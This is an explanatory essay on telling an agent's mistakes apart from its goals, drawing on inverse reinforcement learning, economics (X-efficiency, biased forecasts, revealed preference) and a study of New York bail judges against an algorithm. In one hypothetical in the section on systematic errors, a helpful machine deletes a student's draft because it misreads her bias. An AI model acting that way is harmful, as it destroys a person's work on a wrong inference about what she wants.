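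Some animals need more correction than this. A digger wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to its burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to fetch the cricket. The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away during the inspection. The wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and he repeated this about forty times. "It is storing food for its young" predicts the wasp well in an undisturbed field, but Fabre needed to add "and it inspects whenever it has just put a cricket down". (He also found wasps that gave up the routine after two or three repetitions, a detail that later writers often left out.)

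### What a weak player's mistakes show

The club player from the last section doubted a strong program's goal after one strange move, because strong programs rarely slip. Suppose he now watches a weak program. As before, he assigns probability 0.95 to U, that it plays to win, and 0.05 to V, that it tries to keep the game close. Under V, he still sees a missed gain on half the moves. But a weak program that plays to win slips with probability 0.3, and he misjudges its moves with probability only 0.001.

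After one missed gain, the weights are 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 for a slip, 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095 for a misjudgement and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for V. The probability of V is therefore about 8 per cent. After two independent misses in a row, it is 0.0125 / (0.0125 + 0.95 × 0.301²), or about 13 per cent. V becomes more likely than U only after six misses in a row, compared with two for the strong program.

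The observer can learn more from when the misses happen. A program whose goal is a close game has reason to waste a good move when it is ahead, but little reason when it is behind. Suppose 95 per cent of the misses under V come when the program is ahead, compared with half of the misses under U. If the observer ignored the score, four misses in a row would raise the probability of V to about 29 per cent. If he takes the score into account and the program was ahead every time, the weights are 0.05 × 0.475⁴ for V and 0.95 × 0.1505⁴ for U, and the probability of V rises to 84 per cent.

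But a weak agent's mistakes often have a pattern of their own. Many beginners, for example, relax when they are winning. If 80 per cent of the misses under U also come when the program is ahead, the same four misses raise the probability of V only to 44 per cent. As with trading rules, the observer should also name the other goal before looking at the misses.

### A formula for mistakes

The numbers in this calculation were invented. A computer that infers goals needs a rule that gives the probability of every possible mistake, and the usual choice is the Boltzmann rule:

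P(a) ∝ exp(βU(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the agent takes option a, U is its utility function, and β measures how reliably it picks better options. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it approaches an agent that always picks the best option. For a given β, the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on their difference in utility: P(a)/P(b) = exp(β(U(a) − U(b))). So when β is positive, the agent makes a mistake less often the more utility that mistake loses.

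For tasks with several steps, *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) replaces U(a) with minus the estimated cost of the best plan that remains after action a. For each possible goal, the observer multiplies the probabilities of all the observed actions given that goal by the goal's prior probability.

Under this rule, an observer can infer from an agent's mistakes how strongly it prefers one thing to another. If someone picks tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time, the difference in utility is ln(0.73/0.27)/β, or about 1/β. If they always picked tea, the observer could infer only that they prefer it, not by how much.

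The rule fails when mistakes are systematic, because for any positive β it makes the best option the most likely one. When the delivery robot has only one address to the west, it always goes east first and drives 19.5 km instead of 12. If U is minus the distance in kilometres and β is 1, the rule gives the longer route a probability of about 1 in 1,800. An observer who relies on the rule will conclude that the robot barely cares about distance, or that it likes long drives.

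People make systematic mistakes too. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If we treat her mistake as random error, we can't tell whether she underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias may be worse. If we assume that she overvalues short-term pleasures, we might infer that she enjoys writing all night, and a helpful machine might delete her draft so that she can write it again.

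An observer who correctly understands an agent's bias can sometimes learn more about its goal from an error than from a rational choice. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which an agent stands near a dangerous hole with a reward on either side. A rational agent walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about its preference. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so its choice shows which one it prefers.

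### Planners that stop searching early

Many bad moves happen because the agent planned only a little way ahead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model an agent that plans this way. It examines a limited number of situations, guided by a rough estimate of the distance to its goal. It then carries out the partial plan it has found and searches again.

In one game, the agent walks through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works once. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead may use its key on the nearest door and find another locked door behind it. The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps many hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. When the agent moves, the algorithm gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move. It extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of it, so it needn't solve the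 whole game for every goal in advance.

The researchers compared this with a standard method that does solve the game for every goal and then adds Boltzmann noise. The ordinary version of the standard method sampled situations at random, while an assisted version was given in advance the situations the agent would visit. The table gives the share of games in which each method ranked the true goal first at the three-quarter mark.

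| Task | Possible goals | Limited search | Boltzmann, ordinary | Boltzmann, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

These figures reflect the limits of computing more than the handling of error. The ordinary version did badly largely because its calculations hadn't converged on the bigger tasks, and the assisted version beat the new method on all four tasks. The new method also had an advantage, since the flawed games in the test came from the same kind of planner that it assumed. On games played by five people, the new method ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent of the time with the blocks.

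A comparison with human judgement is better evidence for the model of error. Eight people watched ten maze games, six of them with detours or failures, and guessed the goal as each game went on. Their average guesses correlated at 0.89 with the new method's and at 0.51 with the assisted Boltzmann version's. In one game, the agent picked up a key, then turned back for another. People stopped believing it wanted the yellow gem, but the Boltzmann version still rated that gem highly because it treated walking back as ordinary noise.

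Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, added two more kinds of mistake. Their agent can briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, for example by spelling "paer" instead of "pear", and it can fumble an action. They compared the model with a Boltzmann model and with versions that each left out one kind of mistake. After exclusions, 18 people judged the maze games and 27 judged the block games. The full model correlated with their judgements at 0.87 and 0.86, the highest overall in both tasks.

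In one maze game, the agent wasted a key and could no longer reach the red gem. At that moment, both people and the full model correctly inferred that it wanted the red gem. The Boltzmann model instead assigned more probability to the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach. When the agent spelled "paer", the Boltzmann model rated "reap", which was fewer moves away, as more likely than "pear".

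Simpler models did slightly better than the full model on fumbled actions in the maze, and the Boltzmann model did well on block games where the agent soon corrected a bad plan. The researchers chose each model's settings to match the human answers as closely as possible, though the full model still matched them best under most other settings. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) uses the 2020 algorithm to model people who can give up a point to watch another player. It avoids fitting the settings to people's answers by fixing every setting beforehand for all four of its experiments.

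Both earlier studies gave the observer a short list of goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes possible goals as small computer programs, so the list is open-ended. It also allows for limited rationality in both the agent's choice of steps and the movements that carry them out. Researchers used to choose by hand which beliefs, goals and other mental states the model of the agent should include. *AutoToM* (2025) automates this choice by proposing a model and adjusting it during inference.

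An agent may also be careful about some things and careless about others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) therefore models a human teacher with a separate β for each feature of a task. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might watch the angle of the cup but forget how close it is to a laptop. The robot can ask for another demonstration focused on the distance to the laptop, then give that feature a high β and the others a low one.

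### A losing move with two explanations

All these methods start with an assumption about how the agent goes wrong. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer without such an assumption.

An agent's behaviour can be described as a planner applied to a reward. The reward R gives a number to each action in each situation, like a utility function for single steps. The planner p turns any reward into a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation, so π = p(R). All the agent's skill and biases belong to the planner. The observer knows π perfectly, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, and must infer p and R from it.

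This is impossible from behaviour alone. For any reward at all, there is a planner that ignores the reward and does what the agent does. One might hope to exclude such contrived explanations by preferring simple ones, but three of the most contrived are also very simple:

- The planner follows π whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere. The agent wants nothing.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. Everything the agent does is perfect.
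- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. Everything the agent does is as bad as possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Once a program produces the simplest planner and reward that fit the behaviour, it needs very little extra code to get π by applying the planner to the reward, and only a little more to build any of the three contrived pairs from π. The shortest program for each contrived pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest pair, so preferring short programs isn't enough to confidently reject the contrived pairs. Counting the program's running time as well doesn't remove the problem.

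A fourth alternative reverses the agent's goal. Suppose a chess player moves her queen to a square where a pawn can take it. She may be a good planner who wants to lose, or a perverse planner who wants to win but always picks the moves that serve the opposite goal. The planner −p treats any reward as p would treat its negative, so −p(−R) = p(R). Both explanations predict the same moves in every game, and their programs differ in length by little more than two minus signs. The Boltzmann rule has the same ambiguity, because exp(βU) doesn't change if β and U both change sign. Its users avoid this by assuming β is positive.

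To find out whether the player wants to win, the teacher might show her a better move. If she is glad to see it and plays it next time, he will conclude that she does. But her policy π already includes what she does after such a lesson, so a perverse planner who wants to lose would do the same. The test works only if the teacher assumes that people who see a better way to get what they want will usually take it, a reasonable assumption that he didn't learn from her moves.

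The choice between these explanations makes no difference to prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares them to two theories in physics that always make the same predictions. The choice does matter for helping, because the teacher has to know whether to help her win or lose. Without any assumption about the planner, every policy a helper could follow falls short, under some possible reward, by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

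Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the contrived ones. It has to specify the size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number in someone's mind changes what they will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. They offer this part as a conjecture, and it is less secure than the rest, because a very complex explanation can still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour if the behaviour really comes from something like a planner and a reward.

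Even then, the reasonable explanation would be simpler than the reversed version only by the length of the extra minus signs. In the usual version of the theory, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times less likely. But such a small difference in length depends on the programming language, and in some languages the reversed version would be shorter.

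### Assumptions about error, and how well they work

People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that we share assumptions we didn't get from behaviour alone. Experiments on recorded decisions would need to test how accurate human judges are.

An observer can get more information by looking inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at a poker table with a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob is playing very confidently. If Alice calls, she may want Bob's money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he will win. Her decision process would show whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's confidence. But the observer must know what the parts of that process stand for, which is much harder with a brain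 than with a program whose author has named the variables.

Shah and colleagues first assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks. This helps, but it doesn't exclude the perverse planner, which can be perverse in all of them. They therefore added the assumption either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows its reward in some of the tasks. With known rewards, the observer first learns how the agent plans and then uses this to infer its goals in the other tasks. A chess teacher could do the same by promising a child ice cream for winning, studying her mistakes, and allowing for them when he infers her goals in games she plays for fun.

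They tested this on simulated agents moving around a grid, some short-sighted, some over- or underconfident, and some prone to nearby temptations. Learning how the agent plans could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the planner had to be approximated with a neural network, and the network's inaccuracies hurt the results far more than the learning helped. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the agent's errors did better. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns from cases where the reward is known, on the premise that behaviour alone can't determine what the reward is.

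The assumption that agents are close to optimal can also be stated as a limit on how much they waste. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several imperfect agents who share a goal, and keeps only the rewards under which none of them exceeds its limit. Suppose we know that each of five couriers wastes at most 3 km a day. We can then rule out any goal for which one of their routes is 10 km worse than the best route, and each new courier may let us rule out more. Driving as far as possible would be one of the first goals ruled out, since all five would be failing at it badly. The result is only as good as the limit, which we can't learn from the couriers' routes.

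Children also improve, so a model of their mistakes goes out of date. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied observers who watch an agent that is still learning what to do. They first assumed only that the agent's average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then simply guess that whatever the agent did last time is best. If the agent's total loss over T steps is at most f(T), an observer who acts on these guesses loses at most 1 + f(T) in the simplest setting.

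This reveals which action is best but not how strongly it is preferred. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that, for any method of inferring the whole reward function, there is some agent of this kind for which the observer's average error does not shrink, however long the observer watches. An agent that learns to avoid an option doesn't show how bad that option is. They then assumed that the agent follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β and that its estimates of the rewards improve over time. Such an agent never stops making mistakes, but it makes those that lose little reward more often than those that lose a lot. By counting the mistakes, the observer can estimate the differences between the rewards with an average error that does shrink.

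## Telling a mistake from a different goal in recorded decisions

An economist reading company accounts or court records usually can't question the people who made the decisions, and those people knew things that nobody wrote down. When a decision looks bad, the person who made it may have made a mistake, wanted something the economist didn't consider, or known something he doesn't. A chess teacher, by contrast, can ask a child whether she wants to win, and he sees the same board as she does.

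### Wasteful firms

In the 1960s, economists who studied waste mostly looked at monopolies and tariffs, which lead a country to produce too much of some goods and too little of others. In *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966), Harvey Leibenstein collected estimates of the resulting loss and found most were tiny. One study put the gain from abolishing monopoly in the United States at a thirteenth of 1 per cent of national income. But these estimates assumed that every firm already made the best use of its workers and machines. Leibenstein thought many firms didn't, and called the shortfall X-inefficiency.

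Leibenstein's evidence came largely from individual factories. Advisers from the International Labour Organization had visited firms in several countries and rearranged the work, usually without buying new equipment. Labour costs often fell by more than a quarter, and by 43 per cent at a refrigerator factory in Israel. In Egypt, two oil refineries stood less than half a mile apart, and for years the workers at one produced nearly twice as much as those at the other. The less productive refinery then got new managers and improved quickly with the same workforce. Leibenstein admitted that he hadn't shown these firms to be typical.

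If they are, the losses are large. A monopoly price causes a loss only on the sales it prevents, while waste adds to the cost of everything the firm makes. *What is X efficiency?*, an article on a teaching website, describes the two losses as a small triangle and a big rectangle on a supply-and-demand graph. Suppose a firm would sell 100 units at £10 under competition but sells 90 at £11 as a monopolist. The triangle, which is the loss from the monopoly price, is ½ × £1 × 10 = £5. If waste also adds £1 to the cost of each unit, the rectangle is £1 × 90 = £90.

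According to *Retrospectives* (2011), a history of the dispute, the article provoked fierce criticism because it attacked the assumption that firms minimise their costs. George Stigler, the leading critic, argued in *The Xistence of X-Efficiency* (1976) that people who work harder and produce more give up something else they value, such as leisure. An observer who counts only output will mistake a choice between two goods for waste. Stigler added that economists could do little with the idea of waste until they had a theory of error.

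The two views are hard to separate, because both predict that costs will fall when a competitor arrives. Leibenstein would say that the threat pushes managers to look for savings they had neglected. Stigler could say that the managers had been enjoying an easy life and now stand to lose too much by continuing it. The two views should differ on savings that managers can make without giving anything up. If Stigler is right, a manager who hears of such a saving will take it, whereas Leibenstein's view implies that he may well ignore it until someone forces him to act.

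Leibenstein reported that when the advisers returned to firms in India and Pakistan a year or more later, some of the firms had gone back to their old methods. He blamed a lack of motivation. But these managers knew the new methods and had tried them, so perhaps keeping them up was not worth the effort to them. His evidence on working hours is harder for Stigler to explain. Experiments during and after the First World War found that cutting the working day from ten hours to eight often raised total output. In those cases the workers gained leisure and the firm gained output, so the longer day had not been a trade of one for the other. Yet it took unions and new laws to shorten the day.

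Stigler could still answer that employers didn't know. In *X-Inefficiency Xists*, Leibenstein (1978) summarised one of Stigler's points as saying that X-efficiency is an illusion and that ignorance accounts for much of it. Finding out can also be a poor investment. The forum post *Why do firms choose to be inefficient* suggests that a firm that pays to try a new method gives its rivals something they can copy cheaply. But if an employer missed a gain because he didn't know that shorter days would raise his output, his ignorance doesn't give him a different goal. He is still inefficient relative to an observer who did know, just as the robot without a radio was inefficient relative to the dispatcher.

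Stigler's reply explains nothing if the observer can add any goal he likes after seeing the waste. He could say that an owner who keeps a useless machine values keeping it, just as he could say that Shah's twitching creature values twitching. The observer can test the reply by naming the other goal first and working out where it should show up. For example, if managers trade profit for leisure, then those who own their firms should waste less than hired managers, because an owner pays for his leisure out of his own profit.

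### Forecasts that are too low on purpose

Forecasts are easier to check than factories, because the observer eventually learns the right answer. Suppose a baker decides each night how many loaves to bake, and demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 120. Each unsold loaf costs her £2, and each loaf she is short loses her £1 of profit.

Average demand is 90, but that is not her best forecast. If she raises her forecast by one loaf, she loses £2 when demand turns out to be lower than the forecast and gains £1 when it turns out to be higher. Writing F for the probability that demand is below her forecast, she should keep raising it until

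2 × F = 1 × (1 − F), so F = 1/3.

Her best forecast is therefore 80 loaves, the one-third quantile, which demand falls below one time in three. Forecasting 80 costs her £20 a night on average, while forecasting 90 would cost £22.50.

An observer who compares a baker's forecasts with her sales will see that the forecasts are 10 loaves too low on average. If he takes her number as an estimate of demand, she is not epistemically efficient, because he can predict the direction of her error. But she is instrumentally efficient if he takes it as a decision about how much to bake, since he can't name a better number.

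In 2005 the economists Graham Elliott, Ivana Komunjer and Allan Timmermann showed how to infer a forecaster's loss function from such forecasts. The observer starts with a family of loss functions, each of which assigns a loss to every possible error, and looks for the one that would make the forecasts rational. In the baker's case, the family could include a function for every ratio of the cost of a loaf too many to the cost of a loaf too few. If she overestimates on a third of nights, the ratio that would make her forecasts rational is (1 − 1/3) / (1/3) = 2.

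Some ratio will fit her overall record unless she always errs in the same direction, so the overall record alone can't show that she is irrational. The observer can learn more by separating rainy days from dry ones. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, and she overestimates on half of the rainy days and a sixth of the dry ones. The overall share is still a third, but the rainy days imply a ratio of 1 and the dry days a ratio of 5. No single ratio fits both, so if an unsold loaf costs her the same in any weather, she must be misjudging how rain affects demand.

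Private information can't justify the baker's forecasts, even if she knows about a wedding next door and the observer doesn't. Knowing about weddings would improve a rational baker's forecasts, but she would still set each one so that demand falls below it a third of the time, given everything she knows. As long as she also knows the weather, she should overestimate on a third of rainy days and a third of dry days. A goal that depends on the weather could justify her forecasts. If stale bread is worth more on rainy days, perhaps because a soup kitchen buys it then, both ratios might be right.

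Elliott and his colleagues applied their method to official forecasts of budget deficits in the G7 countries. They found that allowing for errors in one direction to be worse than errors in the other can change whether the forecasts count as rational. A finance ministry might well prefer to announce a smaller deficit than expected rather than a larger one.

### Bail judges and an algorithm

The baker learns every day how demand turned out. But in many important decisions, the outcome is visible only if the decision maker chose a particular option. In New York City, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under the rules there, judges are supposed to consider only whether the defendant will come back to court. If the judge jails him, no one learns whether he would have come back.

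*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, used records of about 758,000 bail decisions from 2008 to 2013. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict each defendant's risk of crime, by which they mainly meant failing to appear in court, from facts that the judge also had, such as the current charge and earlier arrests. In their simulations, following the predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

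These would be very large missed gains, but they depend on guesses about what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge jails a young man with a clean record because he boasted in court that he would leave the country. The algorithm's data include his record but not the boast. If it predicts his behavior from that of released defendants with clean records, it will underestimate his risk and make the judge look too harsh.

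Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem because New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 out of a similar 100. The algorithm then chooses ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The remaining 80 were all in fact released, so we know how many of them failed to appear. If that number is lower than for the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose its additional ten better than the strict judge did.

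The other difficulty, which the researchers called omitted-payoff bias, is that judges may care about something besides whether defendants appear in court. The New York rules help, since they give judges a single official goal. The simulated gains also held for every category of crime, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve them while reducing racial disparities. So a judge who cared mainly about violence or racial equality would also have done better with the algorithm's help. But a judge might also want to spare people who would lose their jobs in jail, or mothers of small children, and we can't list every such goal.

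### A test that allows for many goals

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, pointed out that the comparison with the algorithm also treated the judges as a group, and had to assume that they had similar private information and shared one utility function that was the same for every defendant. He proposed testing each judge separately by asking whether any utility function in a broad class, combined with any private information, could explain that judge's decisions.

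A judge in this class dislikes releasing someone who then fails to appear and dislikes jailing someone who would have come back, but how much she dislikes each is up to her. If she thinks a needless detention is half as bad as a missed court date, she should release anyone whose risk r satisfies r × 1 < (1 − r) × 0.5, or r below one third. Another judge's threshold may be 10 or 60 per cent. The class excludes a judge who wants defendants to run away, although Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't rule out this kind of reversed goal.

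The threshold may also depend on some facts about the defendant, such as age. But suppose it can't depend on his earlier record, which matters to the judge only as evidence of his risk. Then among defendants of the same age, she should have a single threshold t. Everyone she released had a risk of at most t, given all that she knew, and everyone she jailed had a risk of at least t. If her beliefs are accurate, the same must be true of the average in any group:

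failure rate of any released group ≤ t ≤ failure rate of any jailed group

Suppose 40 per cent of the young defendants with long records whom a judge released failed to appear, and at most 25 per cent of the young defendants with short records whom she jailed would have failed to appear if released. Her risk threshold for jailing young defendants would have to be at least 40 per cent and at most 25 per cent, which is impossible. Rambachan calls this a misranking. Private information can't explain it, because a judge who makes good use of what she hears in court still releases only defendants below her threshold and jails only those above it.

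A misranking also shows how she could have done better. Suppose she had jailed ten of those released defendants with long records, picked at random, and released ten of the jailed ones with short records. On average, this would have prevented four missed court dates and caused at most 2.5, with the same number of people in jail. The observer makes this comparison after learning her choices, as the definition of instrumental efficiency requires, so it already accounts for whatever she knew.

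Nobody saw what the jailed defendants would have done, so the 25 per cent has to be inferred. Rambachan also used the lenient judges for this. Suppose that out of 100 young defendants with short records, our judge releases 60, of whom 4 fail to appear, and jails 40. More lenient judges release 95 out of a similar 100, and 9 of these fail to appear. Even if all five they jailed would have failed too, the total would be only 14. Four of the defendants our judge released failed, so at most 10 of the 40 she jailed would have failed, which is 25 per cent.

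### What makes a mistake detectable

Rambachan proved that the test usually can't find a mistake unless it uses two restrictions. The first limits what the jailed defendants might have done if released. If it is possible that all of them would have failed to appear, then the judge may have had perfect private information, and no record of releases can show that she made a mistake.

The second is a limit on the goal, which economists call an exclusion restriction. Some recorded fact has to affect the judge's beliefs about risk without affecting how much she minds each kind of error. If every fact could change her threshold, it could be 50 per cent for long records and 20 per cent for short ones, and the misranking would no longer count as a mistake. Weather plays the same role for the baker, whose uneven errors count as mistakes only if rain doesn't change her costs.

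This is the joint-hypothesis problem again, because a judge who fails the test may have a goal that the restriction excludes. For example, she might fear that a man will attack his wife, and jail him even though he always turns up to court. In that case, she may have predicted his court attendance perfectly and ignored the New York rules. Rambachan found similar results when he counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, which makes this explanation less likely. But he counted a new arrest for shoplifting the same as one for assault, so his result doesn't rule out a judge who cares only about serious violence.

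He also varied the restriction to see how much the results depended on it. He tested the 25 judges who had heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each. An algorithm trained on other judges' cases sorted the defendants into ten bands of predicted risk, and he looked for misrankings between the bands. One or two of the 25 judges might fail such a test by chance, so he also reported a stricter count that corrects for this.

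| What the judge's threshold may depend on | Judges who fail, uncorrected | Judges who fail, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defendant | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

Between five and eight of the 25 judges fail the stricter count. For these judges, no prejudice about race and age, or about race and the seriousness of the charge, could explain the decisions by itself. The last row has the most failures, even though it allows judges more freedom in their goals, which should make the test easier to pass. The likely reason is that the risk bands are drawn separately for each kind of defendant, so each version of the test compares different groups and can pick up different mistakes.

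Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes the paper's 2024 published version as finding mistakes by "at least 20% of judges". That figure comes from the 25 busiest of the 265 judges in the main sample, and the others may be better or worse. It is a minimum for those 25, because a judge who passes may be making mistakes that the test is too weak to detect.

New York judges often set bail instead of simply releasing or jailing a defendant, so some defendants stay in jail because they can't pay. The main analysis counts these defendants as jailed, although the judge may have expected them to pay and go home. Rambachan therefore ran another version that accounted for the judges' beliefs about who could pay, and at least 32 per cent of the judges failed it.

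### Where the judges go wrong

Among the judges who misranked defendants, the largest misrankings all involved defendants in the two safest or two riskiest bands. Where the data were clear enough to tell, these judges reacted too little to the difference between the extremes. In one of Rambachan's illustrations, a judge faces two groups with true risks of 80 and 20 per cent but believes the risks are 67 and 33 per cent. He suggests that such judges may not pay enough attention to the defendant's record, though his test can't show why they underreact.

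An observer with the algorithm can therefore correct these judges only in some cases. When Rambachan simulated replacing their decisions in just the extreme bands, the results were never worse than the judges' own, however he weighed missed court dates against needless detentions. The gain was as high as 20 per cent on his measure, which assumes the worst about the defendants whose behaviour nobody saw. Replacing all the judges' decisions could make results as much as 25 per cent worse. In the middle bands, the judges probably knew useful things that the algorithm didn't.

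*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined pretrial decisions in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, and found some that the recorded facts couldn't explain. The researchers then read the hearing records and the forms describing the alleged crime for a sample of these cases. Every case in the sample involved an error in the data, charges in another county that the dataset left out, or some detail that the judge had mentioned. Someone with only the dataset might have taken these decisions for mistakes.

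A judge's stated reason may still be a bad one. *Man and machine* (2026) argues that judges also pick up irrelevant signals in court and let them affect their predictions. A judge might mention that the defendant avoided her eyes, for example, when this doesn't help predict whether he will return to court. Reading the transcript won't settle whether it does. Rambachan's test might, if she relied on such signals so often that she released groups who failed to return more often than the people she jailed would have.

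The missing charges are a more serious problem for the test. If the judge knew about them and treated them only as evidence of risk, they are ordinary private information and can't cause a misranking. But another county may have asked for the defendant to be held. The judge would then have had to jail him even if his risk was low, and his case would count against her even though she had no better option.

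## Measuring how far an agent falls short of its goal

An agent is either efficient relative to an observer or not, so agents of very different quality can all fail the test. Suppose the delivery robot gets new software. It now finds the shortest route on 99 rounds out of 100. On the other round there is a lone house to the west, and the robot still leaves that house till last. If the shortest route is always 12 km, the robot drives 1,207.5 km over 100 rounds instead of 1,200. The dispatcher can predict the error and name the better route, so the robot is still inefficient relative to her. But it wastes only 0.6 per cent of the distance, and its owner would like a measure that shows the improvement.

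There are several ways to measure how far an agent falls short of its goal, each comparing the agent with a different baseline. The baselines include the agent's own other choices, the best program its hardware could run, its performance on easier tasks, the best possible agent, and chance.

### Nearly optimal behaviour

In 1990 the economist Hal Varian argued that economists should ask how close people come to optimising, not whether they optimise exactly. An exact test treats a wasted penny as a failure, so almost everyone fails it. But for most purposes, a theory that assumes people optimise works just as well if they only come close. Varian wanted to measure closeness by how much people lose by not making the best choice, rather than by how far their choice is from it.

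The size of an error and the loss it causes can differ a lot. The baker from the last section does best by baking 80 loaves, which costs her £20 a night in unsold bread and missed sales. If she bakes 82, which is 2.5 per cent too many, her cost rises by only half a per cent, to £20.10, because errors near the best choice add little to the cost. An economist who looks only at the number of loaves might reject the theory that she minimises her losses, even though it is very nearly true.

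The new robot is close to optimal by this standard, and the dispatcher's ability to predict its one error doesn't change that. But she can calculate the waste only because she knows the robot's goal is a short route.

### A buyer who contradicts himself

The economist Sydney Afriat found a way to measure an agent's waste without knowing its goal, by comparing its choices with one another. Suppose a buyer has £10 to spend on apples and pears. On Monday apples cost £2 and pears £1, and he buys 4 apples and 2 pears. He could have had 2 apples and 4 pears for £8, so he seems to prefer what he bought. On Tuesday apples cost £1 and pears £2, and he buys 2 apples and 4 pears, although 4 apples and 2 pears would have cost only £8. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit can explain both choices, because each day the bundle he passed over was cheaper.

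A set of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if it contains no contradiction of this kind, either directly or through a chain of other purchases. Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that favours more over less explains them all.

His critical cost efficiency index measures how badly a buyer violates the condition. It counts a bundle as rejected only if the buyer could have afforded it with a fraction e of what he spent:

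p_t · x_s ≤ e × (p_t · x_t)

Here x_t is the bundle he bought at prices p_t, and x_s is another bundle. The index is the upper limit of the values of e, between 0 and 1, that leave no contradictions. If e is 0.9, the buyer has £9 to spend each day and can still afford the other bundle for £8, so the contradiction remains. Once e falls below 0.8, he can't afford it on either day, so his index is 0.8.

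Economists often take this to mean that he wasted up to 20 per cent of his money. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that the economist Federico Echenique has questioned common interpretations of the index. The index applies the same e to every purchase, so a single bad contradiction can determine the score. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes two alternatives. Varian's index allows a different e for each purchase and takes the highest average that removes the contradictions. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of the purchases that are consistent with one another. The table applies all three indices to the buyer's two purchases, and then to 25 purchases, made up of those two and 23 others that cause no contradictions.

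| Index | Two purchases | Twenty-five purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Varian | 0.9 | 0.992 |
| Houtman–Maks | 0.5 | 0.96 |

A rare error can therefore produce a low score on Afriat's index, while a habitual one may not lower the score at all. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) points out that a buyer can satisfy the axiom and still miss an obvious saving by buying the bigger bundle when prices are higher. Suppose a household buys ten tins of soup at £2 each in the first week of every month and two at £1 each in the second. It spends £22, but would have spent £14 on the same twelve tins if it had swapped the quantities. Its purchases satisfy the axiom, so it scores 1, although anyone who knows about the monthly sale can predict the mistake.

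### Consistent choices and false beliefs

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used Afriat's index to compare people's decisions. They recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices online, dividing points between two accounts. The exchange rate between the accounts was usually not one to one. Only one account, picked at random with equal chances, would pay out. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 choices and paid the person €0.25 for each point earned in it.

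The average index was 0.881. In an earlier laboratory experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley it was 0.954, even though each person made 50 choices, which gave them more opportunities to contradict themselves. Among the Dutch adults, older people scored about 5 percentage points lower than younger people, and people with low incomes about 3 points lower than those with high incomes.

Someone who put every point in the first account would score 1. That would be sensible if the first account always paid out, but the experimenters had told everyone that the two accounts were equally likely to pay out. If a person can have 60 points in the first account or 90 in the second, choosing the first means giving up a 50 per cent chance of 90 points for a 50 per cent chance of 60. A perfectly consistent agent can therefore have a false belief, or lose money in almost every round. Only 29 of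 the participants almost always put everything in the same account.

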